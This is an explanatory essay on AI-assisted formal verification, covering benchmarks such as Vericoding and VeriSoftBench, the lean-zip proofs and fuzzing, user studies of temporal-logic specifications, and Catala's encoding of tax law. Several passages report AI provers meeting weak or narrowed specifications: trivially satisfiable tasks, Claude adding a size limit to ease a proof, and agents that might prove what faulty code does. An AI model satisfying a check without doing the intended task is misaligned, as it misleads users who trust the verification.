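Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked AI models to write a program for each one and prove that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the sets of tasks differed, but the solvers in Dafny and Verus fill in many steps that a model has to prove itself in Lean. On tasks where the model is given a Dafny program and only has to verify it, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

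One of the tasks is to add two numbers written as lists of 0s and 1s. The precondition is that both input lists contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the output list does too, and that its value is the sum of the inputs' values. The benchmark writes the least significant digit first, so zeros at the end of a list don't change its value, and a program could add a million of them to every answer and still pass.

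Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of translated specifications and found that a few had trivial solutions. In some cases an AI translation had lost part of the meaning, and in others the human author had left something out. They deliberately kept incomplete and inconsistent specifications in the collection, because repairing them is part of the work. The success rates therefore measure how often a program met its specification, which it can do without doing everything the original description asked.

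*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplies the program and the theorem, and the model has to write only the proof. Its 500 theorems come from 23 real projects, including compilers and cryptographic systems, where a proof often depends on long chains of project-specific definitions. Each general-purpose model had eight attempts at a theorem, with up to three rounds of repairs. Gemini 3 Pro did best, proving 41.0% of the theorems when given just the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when given the whole project, or as much of it as would fit. Success became less likely as the chains of definitions grew longer.

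Those models are now several generations old. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its AI agent Aleph had scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, against 69% for its rival Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rivals' scores come from a subset of 100 theorems, on which the provers could also see the earlier lemmas in the same file. Aleph's score probably comes from that easier subset too.

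Verina and CLEVER, two benchmarks from 2025, also test whether models can write the specification. For each CLEVER problem, the model reads an English description, writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written one, then writes a program and proves it correct. In the original tests, models completed only one of the 161 problems from start to finish. On Verina's 189 problems, the best model in the first published tests wrote correct programs for 61%, good specifications for 51% and successful proofs for under 4%, with one attempt at each.

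Logical Intelligence claims that Aleph scored 100% on Verina and says the benchmark's developers confirmed the score. But Verina scores programs, specifications and proofs separately, and the announcement gives only one number, so it is unclear whether Aleph wrote any specifications.

| Benchmark | Specification | Program | Published results | Company claim, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | supplied | asked for | 82% Dafny, 44% Verus, 27% Lean | none |
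| VeriSoftBench | supplied | supplied | 41.0% with selected context, 34.8% with the whole project | 94%, probably on the easier subset |
| Verina | asked for | asked for | 51% of specifications, under 4% of proofs | 100%, task not stated |
| CLEVER | asked for | asked for | 1 of 161 from start to finish | none |

Specification scores matter most to a person who can't read code, because a checker will reject a bad proof but not a bad specification. These scores are also the scarcest. The 2025 figures for Verina and CLEVER are too old to show what current systems can do, and Aleph's 100% isn't broken down to give a separate score for specifications.

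### The compression library lean-zip

lean-zip is the Lean version of the compression library zlib mentioned earlier. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the project in early 2026 with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. According to de Moura, Claude turned to theorems only after a readable Lean version had passed zlib's own tests. With some names shortened, this is the main theorem:

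```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The first line introduces any sequence of bytes and any compression level. The second is the precondition that the data is smaller than one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes). The third is the conclusion that compressing the data and then decompressing it succeeds and gives back exactly the original.

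The size limit is an example of an AI system adding a condition to make a proof easier. Compression itself doesn't need the limit. Lean normally requires a proof that a function will finish, and a common way to guarantee this is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that decreases with every step. Claude chose a limit on the data small enough to prove that the fuel never runs out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. It does little harm here, and anyone who reads the theorem can see it.

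The theorem would also hold if both functions copied their input unchanged, as with the imaginary compression program in the first section. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can open lean-zip's compressed files, or that lean-zip can open theirs. The evidence that lean-zip works with other software comes from zlib's tests.

A stronger specification would include the file format. Senjak (2018) had already formalized the standard for Deflate, zlib's compression method, in the proof assistant Coq, and proved that a compression algorithm and its decompressor undo each other. A compressor that has to follow the standard can't return its input unchanged, but it could still avoid compressing anything, because Deflate allows blocks that store uncompressed data after a short header.

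A similar gap appears in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of writing a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. AI models proved that every decoding table returned by one of his functions has the right size and meets three other conditions. The theorem covers only returned tables, so a function that never returned one would satisfy it. Such a function would fail his tests, however, which used three sample tables from the standard. In both projects, a few ordinary tests exclude useless programs that the theorem allows.

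### Fuzz testing lean-zip

Fuzz testing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see whether it crashes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger used a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that claims of correctness wouldn't lead the agent to give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and executed the program more than 105 million times.

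The agent found two bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covers. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If a file's stated size was the largest possible, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum was 2⁶⁴ + 23, which is too big for a 64-bit number and wrapped round to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes of memory. Attackers often exploit mistakes of this kind to take over a program. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April, list the fix.

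The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but the round-trip theorem probably contributed little to that result, since Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program written in it. The archive reader's own code didn't corrupt memory either, and it had no theorems. Fuzzing of this kind also mostly finds crashes, so it wouldn't detect a compressor that made files bigger.

### Proofs about code that is already in use

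lean-zip is a new program written in Lean, but most important software is in other languages. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a project on cryptographic code written in Rust. The code belongs to systems that let someone prove they ran a computation correctly, so that nobody else has to repeat it. A tool translates the Rust into Lean, engineers write specifications, people and AI provers write proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them.

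Their main example is a short function that determines how much a problem should shrink in one round of a calculation. The engineers stated six theorems about it. Aleph proved two of them in February 2026, showing that the result never exceeds a set maximum or the distance left to the final size. The other four still had "sorry" in place of a proof when Klaus and colleagues wrote in May.

Both proved theorems are upper limits, so a function that always returned 0, and never shrank the problem, would satisfy them. The formal version of the second theorem is also narrower than its English description, because it covers only calls where no more input will be added to the calculation later. Anyone who can read the code can work out that the limit also holds when more input will be added, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

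Aleph and Aristotle, the other prover in the project, did well on proof obligations about control flow and simple arithmetic. People still had to find the loop invariants, handle the harder algebra and decide what to specify.

Lean's kernel checks every proof, so AI output can't make the proofs unsound. Klaus and colleagues extend this to the soundness of the whole result, but the proofs are about a Lean translation of the Rust code, and if the translation differs from the Rust, the theorem is about a different program. An outside analysis had found such differences in one of the two translation tools for certain kinds of Rust code, and the project kept to simple functions to avoid them. When a tool couldn't translate a function, the engineers rewrote its mathematical core in simpler Rust and verified that version. They describe it as equivalent to the original, but the proof doesn't cover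 the original.

Amazon uses tests to connect proofs to the running code for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove theorems about a Lean model, which is roughly a tenth the size of the Rust program that customers use. Every night, according to de Moura, about 100 million random tests compare the model with the program, and no version ships unless the model, proofs and tests are all up to date. The evidence that the proofs apply to the Rust program is only as strong as those tests, but nobody needs to know the right answers to run them.

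### Where verified systems have failed

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which run across several computers that have to agree despite crashes and lost messages. Fonseca's team read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

Eleven of the bugs were at the interface between verified code and the unverified code around it. In one system, a server crashed when a message grew too large for a network packet. Three were in specifications, one of which failed to require that the system carry out each request exactly once. The other two were in the verification tools, including one that could report success after the solver had crashed. The team found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common in unverified systems.

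CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published tests of several compilers on randomly generated C programs. They had reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert they found six cases of wrong code caused by the front end, the first stage of compilation, which the proof didn't yet cover. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the processor's instructions omitted a limit on the size of a number, but the next tool in the chain caught them. They also found a few crashes. After CompCert's developers extended the proof to more of the front end, the researchers tested the new version for about six years of computing time and found no wrong code.

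| System | Specification | Unverified code and interfaces | Tools and runtime | Verified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| CompCert, 2011, without crashes | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| lean-zip, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are impressive, since people were looking hard for bugs. But most of these searches were for crashes and wrong results, which are easier to recognise than a missing requirement. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, claims that errors are at least as common in specifications as in code, but gives no count. The table seems to contradict this, with 5 of 26 bugs in specifications. However, many of the interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding code's behaviour, and the proof takes those assumptions as given.

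Some developers now look for such errors systematically. Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, has no formal specification apart from its own compiler. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, by the investment firm Paradigm, describes an attempt to write one in Lean. Paradigm expects that its specification still differs from the real compiler in ways nobody has noticed, so it runs a contest that awards points for finding the differences.

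The verified operating system kernel seL4 has a published list of the assumptions behind its proof. The proof assumes that the hardware, the startup code and a small amount of assembly code work correctly. It also assumes that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that devices able to write to memory on their own are trustworthy or restricted. The original list included the C compiler, but later work removed that assumption for some processors by comparing the compiled program with the C code. The main proof doesn't cover information leaks through timing.

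A buyer can ask an engineer whether each assumption on such a list holds for a particular product. Proving that the C code matched the design also exposed 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been found by testing and other checks.

### What a proof costs

Proving seL4 correct took 20 person-years, roughly ten times as long as designing and writing the kernel. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Even so, few companies could justify that much effort on so small a program.

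Proving small programs correct has become much cheaper. ImperialViolet describes spending whole days proving quite simple things by hand. In July 2026, several AI models could prove its theorem about decoding tables in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the allowance on a $20-a-month subscription. They had to change the program because its original style was hard to reason about. The finished decompressor is also ten times slower than the standard one.

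Evidence about larger projects is thinner. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to verify the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. He produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. De Moura puts the time without AI at five to six months, which would make the work about four times faster. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas for the harder proofs.

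Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* claims a 350-fold speed-up. The company had AI systems translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant to another. This took about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The speed-up depends on that estimate, because nobody also did the translation by hand. The job was also unusually favourable, since a single definition of a correct translation covers every statement, while most software needs its own specification.

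Proofs also need upkeep, since a change to the program can break them. De Moura calls that burden real and unavoidable, though an engineer on Microsoft's cryptographic library says his team verifies code faster than they can write it. AI systems can repair many broken proofs, but if a change alters what the program should do, someone has to revise the specification first.

Reducing the effort needed to prove code correct doesn't reduce the effort of writing specifications by as much. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM estimates that writing good specifications for eight to ten basic components of modern software, such as operating systems and databases, would take 100 to 120 person-years.

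## Writing and checking a specification without formal training

Someone who accepts a program because it is proved correct must still judge whether its specification matches what they want. Experts take years to write specifications for operating systems, but a person without training might manage a short one. Researchers have tested this by giving people formal specifications and counting their mistakes.

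### Judging whether a specification is safe

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from formal methods research groups. Participants judged rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding their opponents. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about how quantities such as position change over time.

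For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that follows the rules wins, no plan can follow the rules, or some plan follows the rules and can still lose. Suppose the rules require a robot to reach the flag within ten steps and to stay away from opponents. The third answer is right because the robot must also return home to win, and these rules would let it stand still forever after reaching the flag.

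Everyone first did practice questions with feedback, and correct answers earned extra money. On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards that answer. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. This is the more dangerous mistake for someone deciding whether to accept a system, because they would be approving a specification that permits failure.

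The researchers presented the rules as formulas, English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher. They were also very confident, about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. There were only 13 of them, though, and experts in formal methods don't necessarily get much practice at checking specifications by hand.

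Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers whose authors claimed that such specifications were easy for people to interpret. None of the papers included a test on anyone other than the authors.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people to read specifications unaided, but weaker evidence against letting non-experts use specifications at all, because a computer could have done much of the task. The game's rules were precise and the opponents never moved, so a program could have searched for a losing plan and shown it to the participant.

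### A formula that people misread

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler notation that engineers use to state requirements for software and robots. The project began after two of the researchers went to a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the notation. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake, even though some of the audience knew the notation.

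A formula in this notation is true or false of a sequence of moments, called states. Here are the main operators, with `Red` standing for "the red light is on":

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Red` | the red light is on in the current state |
| `X(Red)` | it is on in the next state |
| `G(Red)` | it is on in the current state and every later one |
| `F(Red)` | it is on at least once, now or later |
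| `Red U Green` | the green light comes on at some point, and the red light is on until then |

One survey question asked for an English translation of

`Red => X(X(X(Red)))`

The arrow means "if … then", and each X moves one state ahead. A formula applies to the first state unless an operator moves it, so the correct translation is "if the red light is on in the first state, it is on three states later." Four researchers, and four of the 11 students in the last survey, instead gave a translation that applied to every state: "whenever the red light is on, it is on three states later." That requirement needs a G in front:

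`G(Red => X(X(X(Red))))`

The two formulas disagree about some quite ordinary behaviour:

| What the red light does | Without G | With G |
|---|---|---|
| On in states 1 and 4, otherwise off | true | false |
| On in state 2, otherwise off | true | false |
| On in states 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on forever | true | true |
| On in state 1, otherwise off | false | false |

If an engineer wants a warning light to keep flashing but leaves the G ("always") operator out of the temporal logic specification, a light that flashes twice and then goes dark will pass the check.

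People made more mistakes when they wrote formulas than when they read them.

| Participants | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, and all had used the notation or at least met it before. One task was to write that the red light is on in exactly one state. Several people, including four researchers, made a mistake like this one:

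`F(Red and X(G(not Red)))`

This formula means that at some point the red light is on and then stays off for good. A light that flashes five times before staying off satisfies it, because the fifth flash is such a point. A correct version is

`(not Red) U (Red and X(G(not Red)))`

which also requires the light to be off until that flash.

The participants had no tool to test their formulas, and the students all came from one course at one university. Some mistakes also came from the design of the language. The 2021 students used a version in which X is written `after`, and some put it between two conditions, as in English. The tool accepted the result as a valid formula with a different meaning. When Greenman and colleagues reported this, the language's board agreed to make such formulas an error.

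Engineers who use formal methods at work also find specifications difficult. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, all with some experience of formal methods. Formal notation was at least slightly hard for 44% of them and at least slightly easy for 34%. More of them, 73%, found it at least slightly hard to identify specifications that contradict each other. One engineer explained that anyone can see the conflict between x < 10 and x > 20, but that it is already hard to find when one of them concerns y instead and a third requirement elsewhere links y to x. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure accuracy.

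### How much to specify

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named after the problem of turning what a person informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of asking an AI system to remove the duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], which keeps neither. An AI system will typically write a program for the first meaning without asking which one the user meant.

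A user who wants a program to return [1, 3, 4] for a particular input can at least write that down as a test. This takes a few seconds, needs no special notation and rules out the most likely misunderstanding, but it doesn't specify what the program should do with any other input.

A partial property covers all inputs at once. Lahiri writes two for this example:

1. Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
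2. Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

A program can check these properties each time it runs, which catches a fault only when it happens, or a verifier can prove them in advance. An empty list would satisfy the first property but not the second. Both properties still allow [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, and [4, 3, 1], which is in a different order. Forgetting to rule out duplicates is easy, even in a two-line specification for removing them.

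A full specification would allow only one correct answer for each input, which is the original list with every number that occurs more than once removed and the rest kept in order. It gives the strongest guarantee, but the user has to decide things they may not care about, such as the order.

Specifications quickly become harder to write as programs grow. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, argues that a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer than the application and harder to write. It favours combining property-based tests, strict types and proofs of selected parts. With a strict enough type system, for example, a program that multiplies two matrices of incompatible sizes won't compile. The essay's sample property for sorting has the gap described earlier, because returning an empty list satisfies it. Only the ordinary tests printed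 just above it would catch that error.

Sometimes an author chooses a partial specification because a fuller one would take too long. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, describes verifying small programs for the Ethereum blockchain. One program took data of any length, but the proof needed an upper limit. He couldn't quickly work out the true limit, so he used 2¹⁶ bytes, and the proof doesn't apply to anything longer. He doubted that finding the exact figure was worth the effort. He may well be right, but someone told only that the program is verified won't know about the limit.

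Complete specifications make the most sense when people have already settled the details in writing. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which uses AI agents to translate the published standards for network data formats into a specialised language. A verified tool then generates the program that reads each format. 3DGen has done this for 20 formats. A small company's ordering system, by contrast, has no published standard to translate.

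Lahiri recommends that most users start with tests where a request is ambiguous and add stronger specifications where reliability matters more. This suits people without formal training, who can judge a concrete example much more easily than a formula, although they have to find the ambiguous points first.

### Approving and rejecting examples

An AI system can look for ambiguities in a request by writing several programs for it and finding inputs for which the programs give different outputs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested one such system, TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

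With TiCoder, the user describes a function in English, and an AI model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the function isn't meant to handle that input. If the answer is right or wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with it. TiCoder then asks about another test. At the end, the user gets the remaining programs and the approved tests.

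TiCoder scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. If four of eight programs pass and four fail, the score is 4/4 = 1, and either answer from the user removes four programs. If seven pass and one fails, the score is 1/7, and a "yes" removes only one program. If every test splits the programs evenly, three answers reduce eight programs to one.

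A test that all the programs pass scores 0, so TiCoder shows it last. This is a serious limit because if all the programs reflect the same misunderstanding, their results won't differ on a test that would expose it, and the user may never see that test.

Fifteen people took part in the user study, six from industry and nine from universities. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but only some of them were. Each participant did three short tasks, with a different kind of help for each. In every task, the participant had to find the only correct program among five candidates and could run the programs.

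| | No questions | Approve or reject two tests | Supply the results of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |

Approving or rejecting tests doubled accuracy, a statistically significant difference despite the small number of participants. The smaller improvement from supplying results and the differences in time could both be due to chance. Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs left to compare, usually three or four.

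One task shows why supplying results is harder. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the AI model had proposed 3, some people might have approved it. In another task everyone rejected both proposed answers, which were wrong, but those errors were easier to see.

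If the user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip questions. They ran TiCoder on two large sets of programming problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems for which its first-choice program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes.

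Almost all the participants had at least three years' experience with Python, and after answering the questions they still had to choose among programs by reading or running them. Somebody who can't program could answer the questions about [1, 2, 4, 6] but would find it much harder to choose a program. TiCoder could pick one for them, but the study didn't test how well that works for people who can't check the choice.

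### Showing what a specification allows

Tests can also help someone check an existing specification. A translation into English is the more obvious aid, but translations didn't improve accuracy in the robot experiment, which is the best evidence here on whether they work. Those translations were nearly symbol-by-symbol, laid out as indented lines. An AI system today could write a more fluent translation and answer questions about it, which might help more. But fluent English can also make people more comfortable with a specification they have misunderstood.

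Examples of what a specification allows may work better. Greenman and colleagues asked for a translation of

`G(Red => (X(not Red) and X(X(Red))))`

which means that each time the red light is on, it must go off for one state and then come back on. Several people, most of them students, answered with something like "the red light blinks forever." But a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, since the requirement applies only when the light is on. Greenman and colleagues think people might have avoided this error if the question had also asked for one sequence that fits the formula and one that doesn't.

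A tool can produce such sequences automatically. The user then only has to say whether it is acceptable that a light never comes on, without using formal logic. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example behaviour next to a specification, but they didn't test the idea.

A model checker explores every state a system model can reach and reports a violation as a sequence of states and variable values. Kaleeswaran and colleagues at Bosch built a tool that explains which component and requirement are at fault and highlights the relevant values. They gave 13 engineers the raw output first and the explained version afterwards. Most found the explained version better and quicker to understand. All 13 already knew formal methods. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

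People can also measure how much a specification rules out. Bugrara proposes mutation testing for specifications as well as test suites, which means breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. Lahiri describes a version that needs no program. It starts with correct examples, alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

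Lahiri applies this to an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The flaw is that nothing requires the result to include all the common elements. The corrected version adds that. Here is how both versions do on the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], for which the correct result is [2, 3]:

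| Altered result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | rejected | rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejected | rejected |
| [2] | accepted | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected |
| [3, 2] | accepted | accepted |
| Rejected in total | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Across all the specifications, the automatic scores revealed three wrong labels and two self-contradictory specifications, all of which the human reviewers had missed. Users need no expertise for the scoring except in cases like the last row, where a score can't determine whether [3, 2] is an error because that depends on whether the user cares about order.

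Random testing can also reveal this kind of gap. If a tool finds two different outputs that a specification accepts for one input, either the author doesn't mind which one the program returns or the specification is incomplete. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that property-based testing found about 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code to be incomplete. The people who build such benchmarks know formal methods well, so beginners are unlikely to write more complete specifications.

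### When an AI system writes the specification

Most people without formal training will ask an AI system to write the specification as well as the program. In the 2025 tests on Verina, the best model wrote good specifications for about half the problems. In a test Lahiri reports, AI models wrote postconditions for functions from large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool. Daikon infers specifications from a program's observed behaviour, so it can't distinguish a bug from intended behaviour. The models in that test are several generations old, so the figure probably understates what AI systems can do now.

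*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes the most ambitious project, in which AI agents at GitHub study an existing codebase, decide what to specify, write the specifications in Lean and prove them, with almost no human work. The agents produced over 1,200 theorems across three real codebases and found bugs in a drone's autopilot software.

The number of theorems is weak evidence of quality, because a trivial theorem counts as much as an important one. The bugs are much better evidence. When a program violates a specification that an AI system has guessed, a developer can look at the failing case and decide whether the program or the guess is wrong, even though no person wrote the specification.

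A specification that passes is harder to interpret than one that fails. An agent that infers a program's purpose from its code may specify what the code does, faults included, and the proof will then succeed. Suppose a drone's owner wants a limit of 400 feet, but the software lets it climb to 500. An agent could prove that the drone never exceeds 500 feet. The theorem would be true, and a developer scanning a list of 1,200 theorems might not notice that the limit is wrong.

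Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing subtleties when AI systems translate specifications is manageable, and he is probably right about translation errors. If a translator drops the G from the warning light's formula, a tool can produce a light that flashes twice and stops, and any user will see that something is wrong. A solver can also check whether separate AI translations of the same sentence are equivalent, as people do with theorem statements. Each check can fail, but together they should catch many mistakes.

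Lahiri's objection concerns a different kind of error. He points out that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because only they know what they want. An AI system can translate "remove the duplicates" faithfully in either of its two meanings, but comparing the English with the formula won't show which one the user meant, so the system has to ask. In the drone example, even a perfect translation of the theorem helps only if the reader knows that the limit should be 400 feet.

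Writing and checking a specification takes knowledge of both the formal language and the domain. Knowledge of the formal language includes what the G operator does, where a formula starts to apply, and how to search all the behaviour a specification allows. People, including experts, are bad at this, but tools can increasingly do it for them. Domain knowledge includes how high a drone may fly or what a warning light is for. People can have this knowledge without formal training, and the most useful thing a tool can do is present questions they can answer with it.

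The two kinds of knowledge are sometimes hard to separate. One expert in the Bosch survey found the notation of temporal logic straightforward but said that using it for real requirements was harder. That work takes both kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge can also be divided among several people. Another Bosch engineer said that specifications are especially hard to understand when they have several authors, each with a slightly different view of what they are specifying. If one author would accept an example that another would reject, they have to settle the disagreement themselves before any tool can help.

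## Using machine checks outside mathematics and code

The Bosch engineers can at least settle a disagreement about a specification among themselves, because their company decides what its cars should do. In law or medicine, the people who disagree may answer to different institutions, and perhaps nobody has written down what they are trying to achieve.

### Four questions about a field

Four questions help determine whether a machine could check decisions in a field. Here they are for two examples: whether a suitcase may travel free on a flight and whether a patient may leave hospital.

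1. Can anyone write the requirement down? An airline can: the suitcase must weigh no more than 23 kilograms. "Well enough to go home" is much harder to turn into a rule.
2. Does somebody have agreed authority over what it means? The airline settles any argument about its own baggage rule. Two experienced doctors can disagree about a patient, with no rulebook to settle it.
3. Can anyone model the relevant part of the world? For the suitcase, the model is one number from a scale. For the patient, it would have to include how the illness will develop and whether anyone at home can help.
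4. Will somebody discover a wrong pass in time? An overweight suitcase does little harm even if nobody notices. A patient who goes home too early may get much worse before anyone checks on them.

Even if the answer to one of these questions is no, a machine may still be able to check part of the work. For example, a hospital's computer can confirm that a patient has a follow-up appointment and that none of their prescriptions clash.

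### Tax and benefit law

Tax and benefit rules are among the most promising areas for machine checks, because legislatures already write them more or less as calculations. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for translating such rules into code. Its main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income.

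To qualify, a seller must have owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the last five years. Later paragraphs change the amount. The table shows what happens to a $300,000 profit when the seller meets the basic requirement.

| Seller | Left out of income | Deciding paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Single person | $250,000 | (b)(1) |
| Single person who used the exclusion on another home a year ago | $0 | (b)(3) |
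| Married couple filing jointly, both living there, neither with a recent exclusion | $300,000 | (b)(2)(A) |
| Widow selling 18 months after her husband's death, if the couple met the conditions in the row above | $300,000 | (b)(4) |

Someone who stopped reading after the first paragraph would leave out the full $300,000 in every row.

Statutes usually state a general rule before its exceptions, while programmers usually handle special cases first and let a general rule cover the rest. The programming language Catala keeps the statute's order. The programmer writes the general rule and marks later rules as exceptions to it, and the general rule applies only when no exception does. If two exceptions apply at once and the code doesn't rank them, the program reports a conflict and points to both.

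A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each passage beside it. Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, a set of lecture slides, gives code for the ownership requirement. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
rule owned_long_enough under condition
  total_in_last_five_years of periods_owned >= 730 day
consequence fulfilled
```

The seller meets the requirement if their periods of ownership in the last five years add up to at least 730 days. The statute requires "2 years or more", which can mean 730 days, or 731 if the period includes a leap day. The test needed a fixed number, and a Treasury regulation had already set it at 730.

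The slides also contain a rough, illustrative sketch of the same rule with `> 2 years`, which would exclude someone who had owned the home for exactly two years. A lawyer who sees the sketch next to the words "2 years or more" can catch the error without knowing how to program, which is the main reason for keeping the law and the code together.

Lawyers and programmers write Catala in pairs, with the programmer writing the code while the lawyer compares it with the law. French agencies normally have lawyers write a plain-language description of the rules, which programmers turn into code, often without looking at the statute. Merigoux and his co-authors found in interviews that this description is often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone to the lawyers. Four two-hour pair sessions covered about 15% of Section 121, including its most-used exceptions.

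The lawyer's reading of the code is a weak point. Merigoux and colleagues planted an error in the code by reversing a ≤ sign, then showed the code to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. Only two of those seven had spotted the error, so the other five would have certified faulty code. The researchers called the result very encouraging after a two-hour session. The students didn't know American tax law, and a specialist would probably do better.

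The project also found errors in existing systems. For French family benefits, the team translated 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The translation gave the same results as the government's online simulator on the team's test cases. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code and found a mistake that their tests had missed. The code applied an income limit to families with one child in overseas territories, who are exempt.

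Housing benefits were a bigger job, with 106 pages of legal texts and 7,000 lines of code. Merigoux reports 50 hours of work in pairs and another 120 hours of legal research and other programming. This time the errors were in the law. An executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and it lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022. A related study, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, reports that officials regard errors in published legal texts as fairly normal. It also finds that programmers who translate the law make small choices that nobody notices, such as simplifying a rule.

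The French income tax project had a different specification. The tax office's program dates from 1990 and includes 80,000 lines in a language that only a handful of people can read. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes a replacement for the software that runs this code. Its developers checked the replacement against the tax office's private tests, which show that it calculates the same tax as the old system. The tests can't show that either system follows the law, except where a lawyer worked out the expected results independently.

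A benefits office could use a Catala program to check AI-written software. It could run both on millions of invented households and have a lawyer review only the cases where the results differ.

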